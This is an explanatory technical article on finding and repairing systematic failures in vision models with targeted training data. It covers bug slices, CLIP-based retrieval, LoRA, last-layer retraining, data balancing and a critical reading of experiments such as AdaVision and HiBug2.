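# Repairing vision models with data targeted at discovered failures

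## What does it mean to repair a vision model with targeted data?

A vision model takes an image and returns information about what it shows. An image classifier returns one label for the whole picture, such as "banana", while an object detector returns a box and a label for each object it finds. A vision-language model (VLM) answers questions about an image in text. Developers train these models by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs match a large set of examples. A trained model can score well on average and still fail repeatedly on one kind of image. Targeted repair aims to remove such a failure by training the model further, or retraining it from scratch, on examples that resemble the failure.

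*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical case from a user study. Participants looked for errors in several strong models, including the object detector in Google's Cloud Vision service. One assigned category was stop signs, which matter for self-driving cars. The detector handled them well on a public benchmark, with an average precision (the usual score for detectors) between 0.7 and 0.8, but participants found that it missed stop signs partly covered by snow. They could count an image as a failure only if the detector found none of the stop signs in it, so an inaccurate box alone did not count.

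### Slices and bug slices

One missed sign may be an accident. A whole class of missed signs is something a developer can act on, and the literature calls such a class a slice: a set of inputs that share a describable property. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFix*, make this exact. They give every image a value for each of several attributes, such as colour, background or lighting, and define a slice as all the images on which chosen attributes take chosen values:

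$$S = \{x : a_1(x) = v_1, \dots, a_k(x) = v_k\}$$

For the detector, the slice would be the images where the object is a stop sign and the covering is snow. A slice is a *bug slice* when the model's accuracy on it falls below the overall accuracy by more than a set margin. A bug slice is also a *rare-case slice* when it makes up less than a set share of the training data. Xu and colleagues set the margin at one percentage point and the share at 5%. In their illustration, 3% of the people in a set of portraits have red hair, and a model reaches 60% accuracy on them against 85% overall, so red hair is a rare-case slice. Yellow hair may be just as rare, but it needs no repair if the model does well on it. Whether a slice is a bug slice also depends on the model. In their experiments on celebrity portraits, red hair was a bug slice for one classifier design and yellow hair was for another.

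A one-point margin is thin because some slices will fall that far below the average accuracy by chance. Their portrait experiments used 20,000 validation images (images kept out of training for checking the model), so a slice just under the 5% limit holds about 1,000 images. At an accuracy near 90%, the standard error on 1,000 images is roughly 0.95 points, and it is larger for smaller slices. Gao and colleagues set no numerical threshold and require only that the failure rate be far above the baseline.

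How much a model's failures matter depends on its use. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) cites skin-lesion classifiers that do consistently worse on melanoma, and models that do worse on darker skin, which is scarce in their training images.

### Finding the failures and collecting the data

A discovery method is any procedure that searches for slices or inputs on which a model fails. Some methods cluster the images the model gets wrong, based on how similarly a neural network represents them. Others use a language model to suggest conditions that might cause failures, such as ones that could make a stop sign hard to see. People also propose slices from their own experience, and many tools combine these sources.

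A proposed slice needs images, but photographs are rarely tagged with details such as snow on a sign. Image-text embeddings make it possible to find matching images without tags. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input, with similar inputs getting similar lists. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying texts. One network encodes images and the other encodes text. Given a batch of *N* matching pairs, training raises the similarity of each image to its own text and lowers the similarity of the *N*² − *N* mismatched combinations. Phrases end up close to the pictures that fit them, so a program can encode "stop sign partly covered by snow" and retrieve the images with the nearest embeddings.

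The developer then runs the model on the fetched images and records its errors. Each recorded error is a *mined failure*. It may not be a true error, because the fetched image may contain no stop sign or its stored label may be wrong. The developer then assembles *targeted data*, which are training examples chosen or made because they resemble the mined failures. These examples may be real photographs, generated images, or edited versions of existing images.

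Repairing a detector that misses snowy stop signs takes an extra step. A pass or fail judgement is nearly enough to train a classifier, since the tester already knows which label the image should have. A detector also has to learn where the sign is, so somebody must draw a box around every missed sign. Gao and colleagues had not collected boxes and repaired only a classifier, so the rest of the procedure for the stop signs is what a team with access to the detector would do.

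### Three ways to train on the new data

Fine-tuning continues training the existing model on new examples, and in full fine-tuning every weight can change. Retraining from scratch starts from random weights and trains on the original data plus the targeted data, which is how Xu and colleagues describe their repairs. It requires the original training set and a repeat of the full training run, which is feasible for a small classifier but not for most users of a large VLM.

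Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper form of fine-tuning that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced for language models. A neural network stores most of its weights in large matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix $W_0$ as it was and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is the correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has *d* rows and *k* columns, then $B$ is *d* by *r* and $A$ is *r* by *k*, where the rank *r* is a small number that the developer picks. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million weights, while LoRA at rank 32 adjusts about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so when training begins, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

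Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, used LoRA to repair a VLM with about 8 billion weights. They trained 87.3 million weights, 1.0% of the model, and left the image-processing part unchanged. The run took 4.1 hours on a single graphics card with 48 GB of memory. Training so few weights can still change the model's behaviour broadly, because the correction $BA$ multiplies every input that passes through the layer, whether or not there is snow in the picture.

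For this reason repairs often include *replay*, which mixes general training examples into the repair data so that the model keeps its earlier abilities. Qi and Wang mixed the two in equal parts. A careful experiment also trains a second copy of the model, the *control arm*, in the same way but on generic, random or no added data. Without it, nobody can tell whether the targeting helped or whether any extra training would have done as well.

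### The test-fix-retest loop

After training, the team tests the model again, just as programmers have long rerun their tests after fixing a bug to make sure the change has broken nothing else. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) applied this cycle to text models in a tool called AdaTest. In its inner loop, a language model writes many candidate test sentences, the program runs them through the model under test and sorts them by how badly the model fails, and a person keeps the valid ones. In the outer loop, the user fine-tunes the model on the collected tests, mixed equally with original training data, and then searches for failures again, because tests that have been used for training can't serve as a fair test of the model.

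Their main example shows why one round is seldom enough. A sentiment classifier had been labelling neutral statements about immigration, such as "I am an undocumented new hire", as negative. Fine-tuning fixed this, but the model then often answered "neutral" to strongly worded sentences on the same subject, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". The next round of search exposed this shortcut, and further training removed it. In their controlled experiments on two tasks, it took on average 2.83 and 3.83 rounds before new failures became hard to find. Models trained on only one round of data tended to fail on topics they had previously handled correctly.

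Vision research has adopted this cycle, and some versions need less human effort. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) describes a procedure that reruns its audit after each correction and stops when no practically significant cause of failure remains. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) uses a stronger VLM to test a smaller model and group the new failures into a catalogue of weaknesses with severity scores, which determines what the next training stage targets.

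A retest can take place on public roads. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 robotaxis in December 2025 because they drove past stopped school buses. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes an alleged violation after the update. In November 2026, the US regulator was still investigating whether the fix had worked, according to Chen (2026) in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Neither report establishes that the vision model was at fault.

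### How much a repair can gain, and how little cancels it

Suppose a slice makes up 2% of all inputs and the model gets 60% of it right. Out of 10,000 inputs, 200 belong to the slice, and the model errs on 80 of them. A repair that raises accuracy on the slice to 90% cuts those errors to 20, which raises overall accuracy by 0.6 points. But if accuracy on the other 9,800 inputs falls by more than about 0.61 points, which is 60 more errors, the model is worse on average than before the repair.

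In general, let *p* be the share of inputs in the slice, *g* the gain in accuracy on the slice, and *ℓ* the loss in accuracy on everything else. The change in overall accuracy is

$$\Delta A = p\,g - (1-p)\,\ell$$

and the repair breaks even when

$$\ell = \frac{p}{1-p}\,g$$

A 30-point accuracy gain on a slice that makes up 10% of inputs offsets a loss of up to 3.3 points on the other inputs. If the slice makes up only 0.1% of inputs, the same gain offsets a loss of about 0.03 points.

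Losses of this size are easy to miss. On a test set of 1,000 ordinary images, 0.61 points is about six images, a change that may well be due to chance. *Repair accuracy*, the obvious measure of success, is the share of held-out mined failures (failures that the developer kept out of the training data) that the model answers correctly after the repair. It cannot measure *ℓ*, because the original model had almost no right answers on those items to lose. Estimating *ℓ* requires an *unconditioned test*, which samples inputs regardless of whether the original model answers them correctly.

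The formula depends on *p*, the share of such inputs in actual use, which a benchmark may estimate poorly. Snow on stop signs, for example, is common in Minnesota and almost unknown in Florida. The formula also counts all errors as equally bad. If missing a stop sign is ten times as harmful as the average error elsewhere, the tolerable loss in the example rises from 0.61 points to 6.1, and a developer might reasonably accept lower average accuracy in exchange for the repair.

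### Reach, cost and displacement

Before anyone can call a model repaired, an experiment has to establish, among other things, how far the repair extends. A detector trained on photographs of snowy stop signs may recognise others from the same source and still miss signs under mud or ice. It may or may not improve on bicycles in snow, which the same participants found it also missed. Ribeiro and Lundberg warn of the same problem in text models, where a classifier repaired on some statements about immigration can still fail on "I have a work visa".

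A repair can also cause *regressions*, inputs that the model got right before the repair and gets wrong after it, such as a sign in clear weather that the detector no longer finds. When Ribeiro and Lundberg repaired a model that recognises duplicate questions, its accuracy on ordinary validation questions fell from 91.9% to 91.1%, while its accuracy on a harder outside test rose from 44.4% to 53.8%. They describe the effect on ordinary accuracy as negligible or not statistically significant, although this drop was significant by their own test. In the worked example, a loss of 0.8 points on the other 98% of inputs would more than cancel the gain.

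The remaining question is whether the repair causes new errors in regions that the discovery method does not cover (*displacement*). The participants who tested Google's detector were told to record only missed objects. If a repair had taught the detector to report a stop sign in any red shape under snow, a second search under the same instructions would have found fewer failures and counted none of the false alarms. Ribeiro and Lundberg acknowledge that their own repairs may have introduced bugs that none of their test sets caught.

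## Which failures can more data fix?

A detector can score poorly on snowy stop signs for several reasons, and more pictures of them help with only some. The training set may contain too few such pictures. The detector may rely on a cue, such as a large patch of red, that marks most stop signs in the training set but disappears under snow. The image encoder, the part of the network that turns a picture into numbers, may lose the detail that separates a snowy stop sign from other snowy signs. Or an annotator may have overlooked the sign, so the detector's correct box counts as a false alarm.

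### Too few examples, or too little weight

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. If the training data divide into slices, the average is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_s p_s\, L_s(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $p_s$ is the share of the data in slice *s*, and $L_s$ is the average loss on that slice. A slice with 0.5% of the data adds little to the total, so training can leave it badly fitted. A developer can raise its share by adding new images. The cheaper option is to reweight the existing data, which means counting the slice's examples more heavily or drawing them more often. Reweighting can't help a slice with no training images, and repeating the same fifty photographs adds no new signs or new kinds of snow.

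Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *VISLIX*, tried this on a detector that finds people in photographs. Three practitioners from the driver-assistance industry looked through its errors and saved eight slices, including people with horses, people in boats, people inside vehicles, and infants. The researchers then searched the detector's own training set for images that resembled each slice. In one search they picked the images with embeddings closest to the slice's centre, and in the other they used CLIP to match images to a written description. They repeated the selected images until the new set was as large as the original, and trained the detector for one more epoch (a full pass through the data).

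The detector's mean average precision (mAP) rose from 0.7542 to 0.7878 with the first search and to 0.7845 with the second. In the control arm, one more epoch on the original data lowered it to 0.7265, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. The detector had already trained on the images from the searches for up to 40 epochs, which suggests that it needed more weight on them rather than new photographs.

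The evidence is weaker than the 3.4-point gain makes it look. The score of 0.7542 was measured on the same validation images in which the practitioners found the eight slices, so the repair was evaluated on the images that guided it. A single ordinary epoch also changed the score by 2.8 points, almost as much as the gain, and Yan and colleagues report only one score for each condition.

In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a second repair, targeting the slice "bicycle partially occluded by a person". They took the 3,252 training images that contain a bicycle from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. They scored each of the 7,113 bicycles by how strongly a VLM favoured "yes" over "no" when asked whether the description fitted. They flagged every image in which a bicycle scored at least 0.9 and fine-tuned a pretrained detector with group DRO (distributionally robust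 optimisation), which gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. Each group was a combination of an object class and whether the image was flagged.

| Training | Average precision on bicycles | Average recall on bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 27.20 | 39.33 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the bicycle images | 28.58 | 41.14 |
| Group DRO with the flagged images | 33.59 | 47.09 |

The group DRO run used a learning rate (the size of each training step) five times as high as the control's, so some of the five-point difference in precision may be unrelated to the slice. The method's adaptive weighting probably had little effect. After each step, group DRO multiplies a group's weight by $e^{\eta L}$, where *L* is the group's loss, and Zhang and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.00001. Ten epochs at 16 images per step make about 2,000 steps, so a group whose loss stays one unit above another's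 ends with a weight only 2% larger. All groups began with equal weights whatever their size, so the detector trained on roughly balanced groups. The scores also cover all bicycles, so they don't show how much the detector improved on bicycles behind people.

### A cue that fails in the slice

A model can also fail on a slice despite plentiful training data because it learned a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in training but has nothing to do with what the label means. The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, in which the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A model that ignored the bird and went by the background would get 95% of these images right and the other 240 wrong.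 Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

A model that misclassifies birds on mismatched backgrounds may still have learned what the birds look like. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird stood on its matching background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The network could recognise the birds, but its final layer gave too much weight to the scenery. Pretraining on a large general image collection presumably helped, although they saw similar results on other datasets without it.

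Their repair, deep feature reweighting, follows from this. A classifier first turns an image *x* into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, its features. The last layer then multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The procedure replaces only that layer:

1. Train the whole network on all the training data in the usual way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze everything before it.
3. Build a small balanced set from held-out images. Keep every image from the smallest group and sample the same number from each of the others.
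4. Compute the features of these images and fit a new last layer to them by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i (w\cdot\phi(x_i)+b)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w\rVert_1$$

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random samples, and average the resulting weights.

$y_i$ is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, *w* holds the new weights, and *b* is a constant. In the balanced set, half of the waterbirds are on land, so the background no longer predicts the label, and putting weight on a background feature doesn't reduce the loss. The last term penalises large weights and pushes the useless ones towards zero. Its strength $\lambda$ is the only setting to tune.

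Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, where the model has to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both datasets. CelebA's worst group is blond men, who make up about 1% of its training images, so a 41-point gain on them adds only about 0.4 points to the average, and accuracy on everyone else must have fallen by roughly 4.4 points. If the model will be used on the same mix of people it was trained on, the cue mostly helps, and removing it lowers the model's average accuracy.

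Kirichenko and colleagues found limits to retraining only the last layer. They built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half, where the vehicle determined the correct label. A new last layer could identify the vehicle almost perfectly when the digit agreed with it in 99% of the original training images, but not when the two always agreed. A few counterexamples in the original training data can therefore determine whether retraining the last layer will work later.

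They also tried to make image classifiers rely less on texture and more on shape. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised the share of shape-based decisions from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images produced 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious cues.

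### How much of the gain comes from balance?

Balancing the groups helps even without a special training method. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared several complex methods with discarding images until all groups were the same size. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 of 4,795 images. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

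| Method | Source | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9 | 46.9 |
| Ordinary training, tuned for the worst group | Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 | 79.7 |
| Discarding images until groups are equal | Idrissi and colleagues | 89.1 | 85.6 |
| Group DRO | Idrissi and colleagues | 87.1 | 86.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Kirichenko and colleagues | 92.9 | 88.3 |

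Training on a balanced 5% of Waterbirds beat training on the full dataset by 3.6 points. Idrissi and colleagues therefore question the advice to "just collect more data", since more data with the same imbalance would preserve the spurious cue. But on a text dataset where a spurious cue appeared in only a small part of the data, the best balancing method reached 69.6%, while group DRO reached 78.0%. The researchers suggest that discarding data hurt more than removing such a mild cue helped.

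Reweighting rare images is also more fragile than discarding common ones. A large network can memorise a few dozen rare images, after which raising their weight changes little. In one set of experiments, reweighted models tended to reach their best worst-group accuracy early and then decline, while models trained on equal-sized groups held steady.

The two rows for ordinary training differ by 10.6 points on Waterbirds and 32.8 on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of training settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A repair can therefore look impressive partly because nobody tuned the original model for accuracy on the slice.

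Some researchers had found that last-layer retraining helped even when the held-out images seemed as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* by varying the ratio of rare to common groups in both initial training and retraining while keeping the amount of data fixed. For a fair comparison, they also trained the ordinary model on the held-out images. Last-layer retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out images were better balanced than the training set. The earlier Waterbirds result had used validation images, which are better balanced than the training images. On two other datasets, the earlier comparison had started from models weakened by a poor choice of balancing method.

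Training the whole network at a given ratio also produced worst-group accuracy similar to retraining only the last layer at that ratio. The benefit seems to come mainly from the composition of the data, and it can be had with little compute by retraining only the last layer.

All of this assumes that the groups are known, and discovery methods can sometimes supply them. Zhang and colleagues retrained the last layer using slices that their own method had found, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.4% on Waterbirds and 88.2% on CelebA. The same repair reached only 60.0% on CelebA with slices from FACTS, an older discovery method, so a sound repair can fail when the slices describe the failure poorly.

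Balancing by discarding drops harmless images along with harmful ones. *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more selective method, D3M. It estimates how much each training example raises or lowers the loss on the groups the model handles badly, removes the most harmful examples, and retrains on the rest. It needs group labels for the validation images but not for the training set, and it removes far fewer examples than balancing does. If D3M worked on a slice, that would be evidence that the existing data caused the failure, rather than a shortage of examples.

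### Details that the image encoder loses

Last-layer retraining works when the features already contain the information needed for the right answer. Similarly, in many VLMs an image encoder, often CLIP, passes its output to a language model. If two images that need different answers had exactly the same encoding, the language model would receive the same input for both, and no training on the language side could make it answer both correctly.

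In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected pairs of visibly different pictures that CLIP encodes almost identically. They compared CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder that learns from images without text, and kept pairs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. They called these CLIP-blind pairs. For each of 150 pairs, they wrote a question about the visible difference, such as which way an animal is facing, and gave credit only when the answers for both pictures were correct. Guessing would score 25%. People scored 95.7%, OpenAI's GPT-4V 38.7%, and the open model LLaVA-1.5 24.7%.

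They sorted the differences into nine types, including orientation, counting and viewpoint, and found that larger versions of CLIP improved clearly on only two. Adding DINOv2's features to CLIP's raised one LLaVA model's score by 10.7 points. This suggests the encoder is a cause, although a similarity of 0.95 still leaves a difference that a language model might learn to use. The similarity also compares one summary vector per image, while LLaVA's language model receives hundreds of vectors, each for a small patch of the image.

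Newer results suggest that failures often come from the language side too. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP with the Same Vision Encoder* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) reports that VLMs such as LLaVA do much better than CLIP on many tasks involving spatial relations and fine detail, even though they use the same encoder with the same weights. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compares VLMs with simple readouts taken directly from their encoders, on tasks such as judging depth or matching points between images. The VLMs did far worse, often close to chance, mainly because the language model made poor use of information the encoder had supplied.

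Training only the language part of a vision-language model (VLM) can plausibly repair failures to use visual information that the image encoder has captured, but it can't restore details the encoder has discarded. Qi and Wang left their VLM's image encoder unchanged, so their repair could only teach the model to use its existing visual information better.

A developer can check which case applies before collecting any data by fitting a small classifier to the frozen encoder's output on balanced examples of the slice, much as Kirichenko and colleagues did for birds. If the classifier labels new images correctly, the encoder already captures the necessary information. If it fails, the result is less clear, because the encoder may carry the information in a form that a simple classifier can't use. Training the encoder as well, or adding a second one, is then the more promising option.

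### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Some slices appear to fail only because their labels are wrong. When practitioners in the study by Yan and colleagues examined a car detector's errors at airports, one remarked, "The model is identifying a car, but the labeler did not." Another found trucks labeled "car", so the detector was marked as missing a car when it had correctly detected none. Training more heavily on these images would teach the detector the annotators' mistakes. The labels need correcting instead, in both the training and test data, which can take a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues spent 1,500 person-hours matching errors to slices and correcting boxes and outlines for their benchmark. Even Waterbirds contains known label errors, and Hill and colleagues used its standard, uncorrected labels throughout.

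Ambiguity is harder to remove, because annotators may disagree and each have a defensible answer. A practitioner who examined the chair detector suspected that many of its false alarms on couches came from inconsistent labelling. Suppose that annotators label 60% of couches as chairs, and that these look no different from the other 40%. A detector that always reports a chair will agree with the labels on 60% of couches, and no detector can do better. Adding ten thousand more couches labelled the same way would not raise that limit. The team first has to decide whether a couch counts as a chair and relabel the images accordingly.

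## How does repair with retrieved real images work?

When a model fails on a slice because it had too few training examples, and the slice's labels are correct, the natural remedy is to find more photographs. Public datasets hold billions of captioned web images, so suitable ones often exist. It is harder to pick the few hundred that expose a particular weakness and to show that they helped more than any other few hundred would have.

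### Searching five billion images

Gao and colleagues built their tool, AdaVision, on LAION-5B, a public dataset of about five billion images paired with text. A user types a topic, their term for a slice, such as "stop sign", and the program uses CLIP to fetch the images that best match the phrase. The model under test processes them, and the user marks a few of the results as pass, fail or off-topic. An off-topic image doesn't show the object, or shows it in a way that would never come up in the intended use.

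The next search makes use of the failures. The program draws up to three images from the topic, preferring those that the model got confidently wrong. If *s* is the model's confidence, between 0 and 1, a failed image has weight 1 + *s* and a passed image has weight 1 − *s*. A failure at 90% confidence is therefore 19 times as likely to be drawn as a success at 90%. The program mixes the embeddings of the drawn images in random proportions into one vector $q_i$, and blends this with the embedding of the text, $q_t$:

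$$q = \frac{q_i \sin(\alpha - \lambda\alpha) + q_t \sin(\lambda\alpha)}{\sin\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the angle between the two vectors, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The search returns images that look like past failures when $\lambda$ is near 0 and images that match the description when it is near 1. A user who typed "stop sign" and marked two snowy ones as failures should see more snowy stop signs in the next batch. The program drops images nearly identical to ones the user has already seen.

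After every round, the program retrains two small classifiers in under a second. They predict which of the new images are failures and which are off-topic, so the likely failures appear first. To find new topics, the program prompts the language model GPT-3, for example for unexpected places to see a banana or things that usually appear next to one. It then combines the answers with the topics that have produced the most failures so far and prompts GPT-3 again.

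To measure the effect of this steering, Gao and colleagues had 40 people each test models with both the full tool and a simple text search of the same images. The participants found close to twice as many failures with the full tool. With it, 28 of them found at least one topic with eight to ten failures, depending on the task, compared with 16 using the text search.

New images on these topics also caused failures. The researchers took 30 topics for six classes of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs for training and testing classifiers, and fetched new images for each topic. The classifier, a very large model called ViT-H/14, failed on 28.5% of them, compared with 1.3% of images fetched with plain descriptions such as "a photo of a banana".

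### The repair experiment

The six classes were banana, broom, candle, lemon, sandal and wine bottle. One person searched each class for 20 minutes, so finding the 30 topics took about two hours. The topics included "witch flying on a broom", "lemon tea with lemon" and "wine bottle in a suit case". The researchers sampled 20 images from each topic, 600 in all, and fine-tuned ViT-H/14 on them. Users were told to leave a topic after about ten failures, so the 600 probably include some images that the model already got right.

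Training took only five steps of 16 images each, at a learning rate of 0.00001. If a step means one update of the weights, each run used at most 80 of the 600 images. The control arm trained on 600 images from the same dataset, fetched with generic descriptions such as "an image of a banana". The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs of each arm.

| Test images | Before | After generic images | After AdaVision images |
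|---|---|---|---|
| New images of the 30 topics, from LAION-5B | 72.6 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
| New images of the 30 topics, from Google | 76.7 | 82.9 | 90.6 |
| 12 other hard topics, same six classes | 61.0 | 65.6 | 74.7 |
| 19 control topics, other classes | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.9 |
| ImageNet, the six classes | 87.7 | 93.1 | 92.9 |
| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.4 |
| Five out-of-distribution sets, the six classes | 78.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
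| Five out-of-distribution sets, all classes | 77.7 | 78.0 | 78.2 |

An out-of-distribution set contains images of familiar classes that differ systematically from the training images, such as sketches or artistic renditions. The control topics resemble the topics the model failed on. For example, the model had mislabeled bananas on kitchen countertops as microwaves, so one control topic is "microwave in kitchen", which would show whether the model had learned to predict "banana" for every kitchen image.

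The first row is a fairer test than repair accuracy because the researchers took the first 50 fitting images for each topic, whether or not the original model got them right. Any regression within a topic therefore lowers the score. Accuracy on the 30 topics ended up higher than the model's average on ImageNet.

### How much of the gain needed targeting

The targeted images raised accuracy on the topics by 18.6 points and the generic images raised it by 9.9, so more than half of the gain required no search for failures. On the Google images, the gains were 13.9 points with targeted images and 6.2 with generic ones, and on the out-of-distribution sets they were 6.0 and 4.1. The search itself contributed 8.7 points on the topics, 7.7 on the Google images and 1.9 out of distribution. The 8.7-point difference is well outside the noise, since the test had 1,500 images and the results varied by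 less than a point from run to run.

It is surprising that the generic images helped so much, because the model already classified almost 99% of such images correctly. One likely reason is that training on only six labels made the model more likely to predict them. A topic test counts as a pass if the model names any object in the picture, and every picture in the banana topics contains a banana, so a model that always answered "banana" would score 100% on them. Both arms also gained more than five points on ordinary ImageNet images of the six classes, which fits this explanation. But the explanation has limits, because accuracy hardly changed on the control topics, several of which show a similar scene without the object, such as "black tea no lemon".

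The generic images were also easy, so the control arm doesn't show how much of AdaVision's gain came from using difficult images and how much from using images from the right slices. A stricter control would have used difficult pictures of the six objects from outside the 30 topics. Accuracy rose by 13.7 points on the 12 other hard topics, such as "curling broom on the ice" and "lemon on waffle", even though none of them was in the repair data. That is almost three quarters of the gain on the treated topics, which suggests that much of what the model learned was about unusual pictures of these objects in general.

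The targeted arm had the higher out-of-distribution average, but it did worse than the generic arm on ImageNet V2, a second test set collected in much the same way as the original (69.4% against 71.7% on the six classes). The targeted arm did better on ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings, toys and other renditions (93.9% against 90.5%), and on ImageNet-A, a set of naturally difficult photographs (76.8% against 71.2%). Several of the topics were renditions, such as "lemon clipart" and "toy banana", which may explain the gain on ImageNet-R. If the model's users mostly send it ordinary photographs, the extra two hours of searching may bring no benefit over using generic images.

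### Harm to images the model handled well

Xu and colleagues, whose method retrains the model from scratch, object that fine-tuning on discovered failures can reduce accuracy on images the model previously handled well. Gao and colleagues checked for this by measuring accuracy on control topics, which went from 91.3% to 91.9% in their main results but to 91.2% in an appendix table. It is therefore unclear whether accuracy rose or fell, but it changed by less than a percentage point either way.

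ImageNet accuracy stayed at 88.4%. The validation set has 50,000 images, so since the rounded figure didn't change, the number classified correctly changed by fewer than 50. The six treated classes account for 300 images and gained about 16 correct predictions. The other 994 classes could therefore have lost at most about 65, or 0.13 points, and probably lost fewer.

This is good evidence that the repair did little harm, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers chose training settings that had degraded ordinary accuracy only slightly in early experiments, so the result shows that such settings exist for this model. They repaired six of a thousand classes, in one round, and warn that smaller models may forget more easily.

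### Choosing images by error slice

AdaVision needs a person to steer the search. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, removed most of that work. Their system has four steps:

1. A multimodal language model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, looks at pairs of images from the dataset and proposes attributes that distinguish them. These describe the main object, the background and the image as a whole, for example pose, clutter and resolution.
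2. The language model fixes a list of allowed values for each attribute and tags every validation image with them. Tagging 10,000 images takes about half an hour with 50 parallel queries.
3. A program lists every combination of up to three values that occurs in at least ten images. A combination is an error slice if the model scores at least 20 points below its overall average on it.
4. The language model tags a pool of new images in the same way, and the program picks those that belong to the slices with the lowest scores.

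A margin of 20 points is much stricter than the one point that Xu and colleagues use, but the slices can be tiny. A model that is right 78% of the time will, by chance, get five or fewer images right in about one of every twenty sets of ten. The system found 1,086 error slices for one small classifier on only five classes. The repair starts with the lowest-scoring slices, and small slices are the most likely to score very low by chance, so some of the slices it targets are probably not real weaknesses.

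Chen and colleagues tested the repair on three tasks. In classification, the model distinguishes five kinds of bear, including teddy bears. In pose estimation, it locates the joints of a person's body, mostly to check rehabilitation exercises. In detection, it finds cars and pedestrians in KITTI, a public collection of street scenes. The control added the same number of images, chosen at random from the same pool. Another comparison used HiBug, an earlier version of the system with simpler attributes. Scores are on a scale of 0 to 100 and are averaged over five runs.

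| Task | Images added | Original | Random | HiBug | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (accuracy) | 500 | 78.0 | 81.7 | 83.2 | 83.9 |
| Pose estimation (average precision) | 1,241 | 82.2 | 82.9 | 83.1 | 83.9 |
| Detection (mean average precision) | 500 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 68.3 |

Randomly selected images account for 63% of the gain in classification, 41% in pose estimation and 13% in detection. Only the classification task used newly collected web images. The researchers gathered 5,000 from image search engines, set aside 250 as a test set, and let each method choose from the rest. The classifier had trained on ImageNet, so even random web images would have helped it adjust to the new source. In classification, targeted selection beats random selection by 2.2 points, or about five or six of the 250 test images. Averaging over five runs does little to reduce the uncertainty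 from such a small test set, because all five runs use the same test images.

The detection model had already trained on 1,000 KITTI images before the repair. Another 500 random images from the same source added almost nothing, while 500 chosen ones added 3.2 points. This is the clearest case for targeting in the table. KITTI also includes boxes around the objects, so the researchers could repair the detector without drawing any. Pose estimation fits the pattern less neatly. Its model had trained on public photographs and the new images came from a private collection, yet random images from that collection still added little.

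Chen and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that bears directly on the objection from Xu and colleagues. They fine-tuned the small classifier for 20 epochs on 20 images matching one error slice, sitting white teddy bears. Accuracy on that slice rose from 50.0% to 87.5%. Accuracy also rose from 84.0% to 86.2% on error slices that overlapped with it, such as other white bears, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on slices that didn't overlap.

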